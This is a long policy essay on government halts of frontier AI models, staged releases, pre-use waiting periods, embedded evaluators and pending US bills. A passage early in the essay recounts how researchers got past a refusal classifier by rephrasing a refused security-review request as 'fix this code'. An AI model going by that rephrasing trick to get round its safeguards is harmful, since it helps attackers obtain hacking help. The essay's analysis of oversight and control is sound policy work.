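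The administration argued that the bypass gave people access to dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had been too slow to respond. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Officials also accuse the company of failing to honour the recent executive order in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An official said that the government didn't treat other companies' models as threats because none was as capable as Mythos.

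Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing special about Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same flaws: Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

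thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a fuller account from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report. The researchers used some software with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work. But an attacker can also use a list of repairs to see where the flaws were, so a classifier might reasonably block some harmless requests.

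Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, and the first talks ended two days later with the order still in force. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA then judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts of CAISI's view could be true, since a strong safeguard may still fall short of what officials want for a particular model.

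On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because only selected organisations could use it. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

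### When a false alarm is worth its cost

The evidence made public so far suggests that this bypass was mostly a false alarm. Some officials told The New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. However, much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic gave the report to. The government says it ran its own tests, but the news reports don't describe the results.

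A false alarm isn't necessarily a bad decision, any more than an unnecessary evacuation is. A halt is worthwhile if:

probability of harm × harm the halt would avoid > cost of the halt

Suppose an 18-day halt costs a developer and its customers $200 million. An official thinks that, without the halt, there is a 1% chance that criminals will use a gap in the model's safeguards to do $50 billion of damage. If the halt would prevent all of that damage, it would avoid an expected $500 million of harm. The official should therefore order it, even though 99 out of 100 such alarms will be false.

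The company then argues that criminals could do 90% of the same damage with other models. If so, the halt would prevent only $5 billion of harm, with an expected value of $50 million, and would no longer be worthwhile. The company may also think an attack is much less likely.

| View | Chance of harm | Harm avoided | Expected harm avoided | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million | Yes |
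| Official's probability, company's view of other models | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | No |
| Company | 0.1% | $5 billion | $5 million | No |

The probability is hard to agree on because there is no long record of similar bypasses to calculate it from. Even the NRC, with decades of experience of reactors, first estimated the added risk at Davis-Besse to be about 1,200 times lower than it later did. With Fable 5, the two sides had also seen different evidence, and Anthropic complained that the government had described its concern only verbally. Both sides had other reasons for their positions too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the administration had been in a dispute with the company for months over military use of its models.

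How much harm a halt would prevent depends on what else an attacker could use. Anthropic's answer about other models was therefore strong for the particular technique in Amazon's report, but weaker as a defence of Fable 5 in general. A different bypass might give people access to abilities that only a Mythos-class model had, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that works across many kinds of hacking. The company argued that its safeguards made such a bypass hard to find and that its monitoring would detect attacks quickly.

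A short halt can be worthwhile even when a long one isn't. Suppose experts need two days to establish whether the gap is dangerous. Two days of the hypothetical halt cost about $22 million. In 99 cases out of 100 the halt ends there, and in the remaining case it lasts the full 18 days:

expected cost = (0.99 × $22 million) + (0.01 × $200 million) ≈ $24 million

This is less than the $50 million of expected harm in the table's second row. The official should therefore order a two-day halt even if the company is right about other models, as long as the experts can reliably tell a real danger from a false alarm.

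On the evening of the June order, Anthropic said it had already seen other public models find the same flaws. Officials could have repeated that test within days, but they had no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify a halt. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could discover the method. The first two criteria relate to how much harm could result, and the last two to how soon. But the companies drafting the standard develop or sell AI models themselves, so a regulator would need to check their scores.

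The June halt caused problems that continued after it ended. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Kahn reports that customers, especially in Europe, concluded they needed alternatives to US models in case the government switched one off again. He also reports that more US businesses were discussing open models, the most capable of which were Chinese. If customers move to models they can download, the next halt will protect fewer people, because no government can switch those models off.

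False alarms may also make people less willing to believe a real one. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in his industry thought the order had a factual basis. The commentator thezvi also criticises the order in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, but warns against assuming the company will be right next time. He later wrote that the White House needs to be able to demand a model's removal and deserves some deference in an emergency, but should have to justify the claim afterwards. He also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked.

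### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can reduce the harm from both missed dangers and false alarms by starting with a small group of users. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, deciding in April against a general release because of the model's hacking abilities. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, says the model found more than ten thousand flaws in systems that people had believed to be highly secure.

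The first outside users of Mythos Preview were 12 US technology and financial companies. About 40 US software companies followed, and Anthropic added 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. Access widened from 12 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, 105 days after it began using Mythos Preview internally in February and 63 days after it announced that model in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic went from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

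Limited access gave defenders time to repair flaws and let the government object to individual users. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at officials' request. Removing one customer is much less disruptive than switching off a model for everyone, so officials can act on weaker evidence.

But the selection of users also caused a dispute. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that they had already approved. Officials suspected that one of the additions had ties to China, and they trusted the company less as a result. A staged release protects people only if somebody checks each new group of users, which becomes harder as the groups grow.

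In late June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages too. The request came out of talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". On 26 June OpenAI announced that only approved customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first, and about 20 had approval, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

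OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limits partly because the model might have unforeseen abilities when people combined it with other tools. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after it was announced. The time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 was more than four times as long.

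The two government interventions in June affected users differently. Fable 5 already had many users, so the order interrupted people's work and forced businesses to find replacements. OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6, so a delay mainly meant starting later. If officials had found a serious problem, they would have had to cut off only about 20 customers. This resembles stopping deliveries of a new aircraft while the fleet is small.

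Limiting customer access does not prevent harm that begins inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack, which started two days after GPT-5.6's public release.

OpenAI also said that government approval of individual customers should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing who could use the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." The legal basis of the Fable 5 order was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on export powers never designed for AI models that people use over the internet.

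## Creating time by rule: waiting periods, embedded evaluators and halting powers

US officials improvised both of their June interventions, which restricted Fable 5 for 18 days and delayed GPT-5.6's general release by 13. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed an automatic delay before developers could use a new model to help build the next one, an especially risky use. Congress would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would apply to every frontier model, so nobody would first have to show that a particular one was dangerous.

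### What a waiting period buys

Amodei is concerned about a model building its successor with no human involvement, which he called "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. A waiting period would give people time to study each model before it contributed to the next.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. According to Freedom Bunker, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on future models, although safety work is exempt. The Straits Times reports that Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

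The rule covers only one use of a model. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a hacking test. The rule also exempts safety work, so somebody has to decide what qualifies. For example, engineers might ask a new model to write a program that detects cheating during training. The program makes later models safer, but it may also make training more efficient by reducing waste. Under a voluntary rule, Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt.

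How much a wait holds back depends on how fast models are improving. If an ability doubles every four months, or about 122 days:

growth during the wait = 2^(days waited ÷ 122)

The last column of the table assumes that testing starts the day training ends and that a halt takes 35 days, as in the invented case at the start.

| Wait | Growth on trend | Time left after a 35-day response |
|---|---|---|
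| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 1.08 times | None; the halt comes 21 days late |
| 60 days (Amodei's minimum) | 1.4 times | 25 days |
| 90 days (Amodei's maximum) | 1.7 times | 55 days |

If the best model could do tasks that take an expert 10 hours, the trend would extend that to almost 11 hours after 14 days, 14 hours after 60 and nearly 17 after 90. Anthropic's 14-day rule would therefore hold back very little growth even if all progress stopped during the wait, which it doesn't. The wait may still give Anthropic's own staff enough time to find a problem and keep the model out of research, since they don't need to persuade anyone outside the company. A regulator would need closer to 60 days.

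Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Both restrain a process that feeds on itself, and both rely on rules that people agreed on beforehand. But control rods can end a chain reaction, while a waiting period only lengthens the time between one generation of models and the next. It is more like delayed neutrons, which slow a reactor enough for people to control it but help only while the reaction can't grow without them. Similarly, making the newest model wait will do little if the models already in use can speed up research enough by themselves.

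Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of waiting periods using the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

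An invented example shows how the waits add up. Suppose each new model makes research 1.4 times as fast as the model before it. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do what would have taken about 43 days with the new one, so they lose 17 days:

days lost per generation = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

Over seven generations they lose about 120 days. That is longer than one 60-day wait because every generation has to wait, but much shorter than the 420 days the seven waits add up to. If each new model tripled the speed of research, they would lose 40 days per generation. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need time to study it.

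In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and 2.1 days under the 60-day rule. At the lower rate, even a 90-day wait would gain only about six months.

These figures depend on the takeoff model, particularly on how much it assumes AI speeds up research. If a shortage of chips limits research more than a shortage of good ideas and engineering, a better AI model adds less, so going without it slows research less. Developers might also respond to the rule by finishing new models more often, which would keep the best permitted model close to the newest.

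Besides delaying superintelligence, a wait would give testers 60 days with each model before it could contribute to the next, however soon superintelligence arrived. For a regulator deciding whether to halt one model, those 60 days matter more than the 126 days.

### Starting the clock

A wait that begins "after training" is easy to evade, because training has no clear end. A developer could declare a model finished, start the waiting period and keep improving the model through post-training. The model in use by the fourteenth day might be quite different from the one people had tested.

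annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes attaching the clock to each checkpoint instead:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint, calculates its hash and files the hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters.
2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90.
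3. Meanwhile, the developer may continue training the model and file later checkpoints, each with its own clock.
4. When the period ends, staff may use that checkpoint for other work, but not any later one whose clock is still running.

If the developer files a checkpoint every five days and the wait is 10 days, its staff can use the day 20 checkpoint on day 30. Their use of the model lags at least 10 days behind its training. With a 90-day wait and a 95-day pretraining run, a checkpoint filed on day 5 would become usable only as pretraining ended.

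The fingerprint would change if even one of the model's parameters changed, but nobody could use it to reconstruct the model. The auditor could therefore confirm that the model in use was the one the developer had filed on a given date, without keeping a copy that thieves might steal. The fingerprint could not show that anyone had tested the checkpoint properly, or that nobody had used it secretly during the wait. Checking either would require access to the company's records and computers.

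annawang considered making the next stage of training wait as well, but rejected this for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would cost them time. They would also accumulate improvements to their methods during the wait and could apply them all at once when it ended, producing the kind of jump that testers find hardest to catch.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. It would exempt models below a minimum level of ability and penalize developers who wrongly claimed that a model was not covered. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for example if a newly trained model could counter a harmful one that was already causing damage. Defenders might need such an exception. The June order, for instance, took Mythos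 5 away from companies that were using it to find flaws in their software.

The waiting period might have to be longer for more capable models because some problems take longer to appear in them. Testers can find out in an afternoon whether a model will answer a forbidden question, but they may need weeks to learn how a large group of agents behaves together, or what a model with a long memory does late in a lengthy task.

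annawang notes that the AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer delay, allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. If abilities doubled every four months, the best model allowed to do research would be just over a fifth as capable as the newest. If each day of a nine-month wait delayed superintelligence by as much as each day of a 60-day wait does in Gould and Bostock's results, superintelligence would come about 19 months later, which is within the range that Amodei said would help. But the delay gained per day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer, so 19 months is probably too high.

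### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic adopted the 14-day rule and delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. The releases will resume when the company is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker, and the pretraining delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

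Amodei said the pretraining delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. If Anthropic fixed them all in six weeks, it fixed about 430 a day, so probably either most were minor or AI did much of the work. The number is still some evidence for his claim that a developer can use extra time well, and many of the fixes may also protect later models.

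The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company would have started training in November. Filing fingerprints wouldn't solve this, because a model has no checkpoints before training starts. An evaluator with access to the company's plans and chip use could see whether a large run had begun, but only if the evaluator knew about every group of computers the company rents.

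### Evaluators who can see but cannot stop

Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access", and says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators since he proposed the idea in September. During eleven weeks of such access at the company, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much progress had accelerated.

But METR could only report what it found, and Anthropic could remove evidence from the published version. An evaluator who works inside a company by invitation has no legal power to stop a training run. Legal power alone isn't enough either. The NRC had the authority to shut down Davis-Besse, but its resident inspectors there missed what the warning signs meant. An evaluator at an AI company would need a way to get a second opinion quickly and an official who could act on it.

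Other company leaders have supported slowing down in principle. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The day after the essay, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and argued that a law was needed to put them in every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

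The White House has moved faster than Congress, though with less legal force. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government's new SI Force then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired on the last day would start work at most a month before Anthropic's next pretraining run, if that run begins in January as planned. Learning how a large company works usually takes longer than that, and hiring an auditor does not by itself give anyone the power to stop the run.

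The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide risk, the Commission can require measures to reduce it. Officials need evidence to meet that standard, but they don't have to wait until harm is imminent.

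However, the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has little power over a model that a developer uses only for its own research. A withdrawal would also be limited to the EU. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality, but a company can block users by location much more easily than by nationality.

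### What the bills in Congress would allow

By early December, members of Congress had written three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Two narrower bills would divide the work differently.

| Bill | Who tests or assesses | Stage | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
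| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and before release | Commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Audits of developers' practices and responses to risk | Commerce secretary can suspend development in an emergency (July version) |
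| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Before release and after major changes | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None; companies report incidents | After an incident | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest of the three major bills, because evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally. This matters if the danger lies in using the model for AI research, since a check before release could come weeks or months too late. The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December.

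The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. In the earlier example, a legal limit that slowed the ability's doubling time from four months to eight would give testers 16 months of notice instead of eight.

Such a limit requires somebody to measure the growth reliably. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models by spring 2026, and a limit on a broad index could miss a jump in one dangerous skill. Chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure, but a developer held to the same number of chips would still benefit from better algorithms. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

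The bills also differ in how much evidence officials would need. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

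Requirements like these protect companies from halts based on vague fears. But they can use up the lead time, because a danger becomes imminent only when little time remains. In the invented case, harm comes 40 days after the first usable sign. If "imminent" means within 10 days, officials can't act until day 30. If they have already studied the evidence and prepared an order, the developer can finish shutting down the model on day 35. If they start their 20-day decision only on day 30, the shutdown finishes on day 55, 15 days after the harm. Since nobody knows the date of harm in advance, showing that it will come within 10 days may be harder than showing that the model is dangerous.

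The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting the commerce secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. An ability that doubled every four months would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

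During those 18 months, the commerce secretary could halt a model but would not yet have the bill's system of tests and evaluators. Officials would depend on what companies, their rivals or intelligence agencies told them. They were in much the same position in June, when a phone call from Amazon's chief executive helped prompt the order against Fable 5.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to shut down their systems. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. But the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, happened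 during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill's main power might not have applied to it.

None of this is law yet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A strong bill would therefore need Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor so far.

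States could still act in the meantime, since none of the three major bills would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations in several areas. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which is quick for Congress but longer than the hypothetical 35-day response.

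### The case against approval before release

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI publicly supported licensing the most powerful AI models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The US government later turned against such regulation, and lawmakers increasingly favoured requiring companies to publish their own safety frameworks. The MONITOR Act would revive the licensing approach.

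Hashim and colleagues say licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though the administration officially rejects it. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, but explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An earlier draft reportedly included a 90-day review before release. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the administration shelved that draft in May after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

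One argument against approval is that the government may lack the staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on proposals OpenAI made in June, points out that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. Suppose CAISI can examine one model at a time and needs 30 days for each, so that it can finish 12 a year. If five companies each produce four models a year, eight of the 20 will still be waiting at the end of the first year. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

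The default determines what happens to those eight. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval would stay off the market, so a backlog would hold up harmless and dangerous models alike. The American AI Security Act, introduced by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, gives the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, but allows release if the government misses its deadline, so a backlog would let dangerous models through. Amodei's waiting period also ends automatically unless an agency extends it, so it would work like an approval requirement only if the agency had enough people to notice problems in time.

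Private testers could clear a backlog, but building a new industry of them would take time. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier developers to test. Gottheimer argues that private organisations also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

It is also unclear what a model would have to do to earn approval. Aviation authorities can calculate how strong a wing must be and check whether a design meets that requirement. For AI, officials and Anthropic could not agree in June on how serious a gap in a model's safeguards had to be to justify a halt. Without a standard, officials might refuse every model that made them nervous, or they might approve whatever passed the available tests, which could lead people to trust an approved model more than the evidence justified.

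OpenAI supports common safety rules, but in June it said that government approval of individual customers should not become the long-term default. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, recently called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues. These positions are compatible, since a company can be required to meet a standard without having to seek permission for each release. Common Dreams judged Amodei's proposal more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

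A standard without an approval step delays safe models less, but the regulator must identify a dangerous model and intervene before the company moves ahead. Approval therefore makes most sense at the few points where a mistake would be hard to reverse, such as publishing an open-weight model or letting a much more capable model work on its successor. A company can withdraw a minor chatbot update within days, so regulators have much less reason to require approval for one.

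### Who would write and enforce the rules

Some critics think such rules would mainly protect the biggest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea, according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that if the rules cover only frontier developers that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

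The bills are written to spare small companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would adjust its audits to a company's revenue and resources. A start-up that uses someone else's model would therefore avoid most of the cost.

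Le Pogam's argument is stronger for companies just above the threshold. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 10% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 billion spends 0.1%. Thresholds based on revenue can also miss dangerous models. A new system has no revenue from the previous year, and a model that a company keeps for its own research may never earn anything directly. A threshold based on capability or computing power would match the danger better, though it would sometimes catch small companies too.

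He also objects that Amodei devotes pages to making AI behave as intended but none to ensuring that the officials who would control it do so too. A government could use a halting power to punish a company it disliked, help a favoured rival or demand something unrelated to safety. The Fable 5 dispute gives some reason to worry about this, because the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months when it issued the order.

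But that order also shows that the US government already claims such a power, without any agreed standard of evidence. A good law could make misuse harder by requiring officials to put their reasons in writing, setting a date on which an order would expire unless they renewed it, and letting a court review the evidence quickly. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process" as well as strong oversight. Such safeguards take time, so it would make sense for a company to obey a short emergency order first and challenge it afterwards.

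### Rivals who do not wait

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day rule adds to that delay. It delays superintelligence by 37 days in Gould and Bostock's results, so the two measures together could set Anthropic back about 11 weeks. A lead of a few months would nearly disappear if rivals didn't do the same.

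Google shows no sign of following. One critic contrasted Amodei's call for a halt to recursive self-improvement with Google's apparent progress towards it. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. The main reason for Amodei to want a law is that it could make US companies wait equally. It would also allow a longer wait than any company is likely to choose alone.

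US law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months behind most of the time. If the whole US industry took 126 days longer to reach superintelligence, it would use up about a third to two-thirds of that lead. The 37-day delay would use up only 10 to 20%. So a 60-day wait would seem to leave the US ahead even without an agreement with China, provided that Amodei's estimate is right and Chinese developers don't speed up. They might even slow down somewhat if they learn partly from US models.

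On the same figures, however, a year's delay would use up the entire lead, and Amodei rejects anything that would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The delays he thinks would greatly reduce the risk are therefore about as long as the lead he wants to preserve, or longer. He can have both the delay and the lead only if China slows down too, or if export controls on chips hold its developers back.

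Those who want a ban think he is trying to preserve the wrong thing. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to outlaw superintelligence permanently, defining it partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Casar opposes building AI too powerful for people to control, at any pace. A ban would remove the need to decide case by case whether a model was dangerous, but officials would still need tests to tell when a developer was getting close to the forbidden level. They would also have to deal with developers in countries without a ban.

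Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He has welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could carry a warning between the two governments within hours, but it wouldn't oblige either to make its developers wait.
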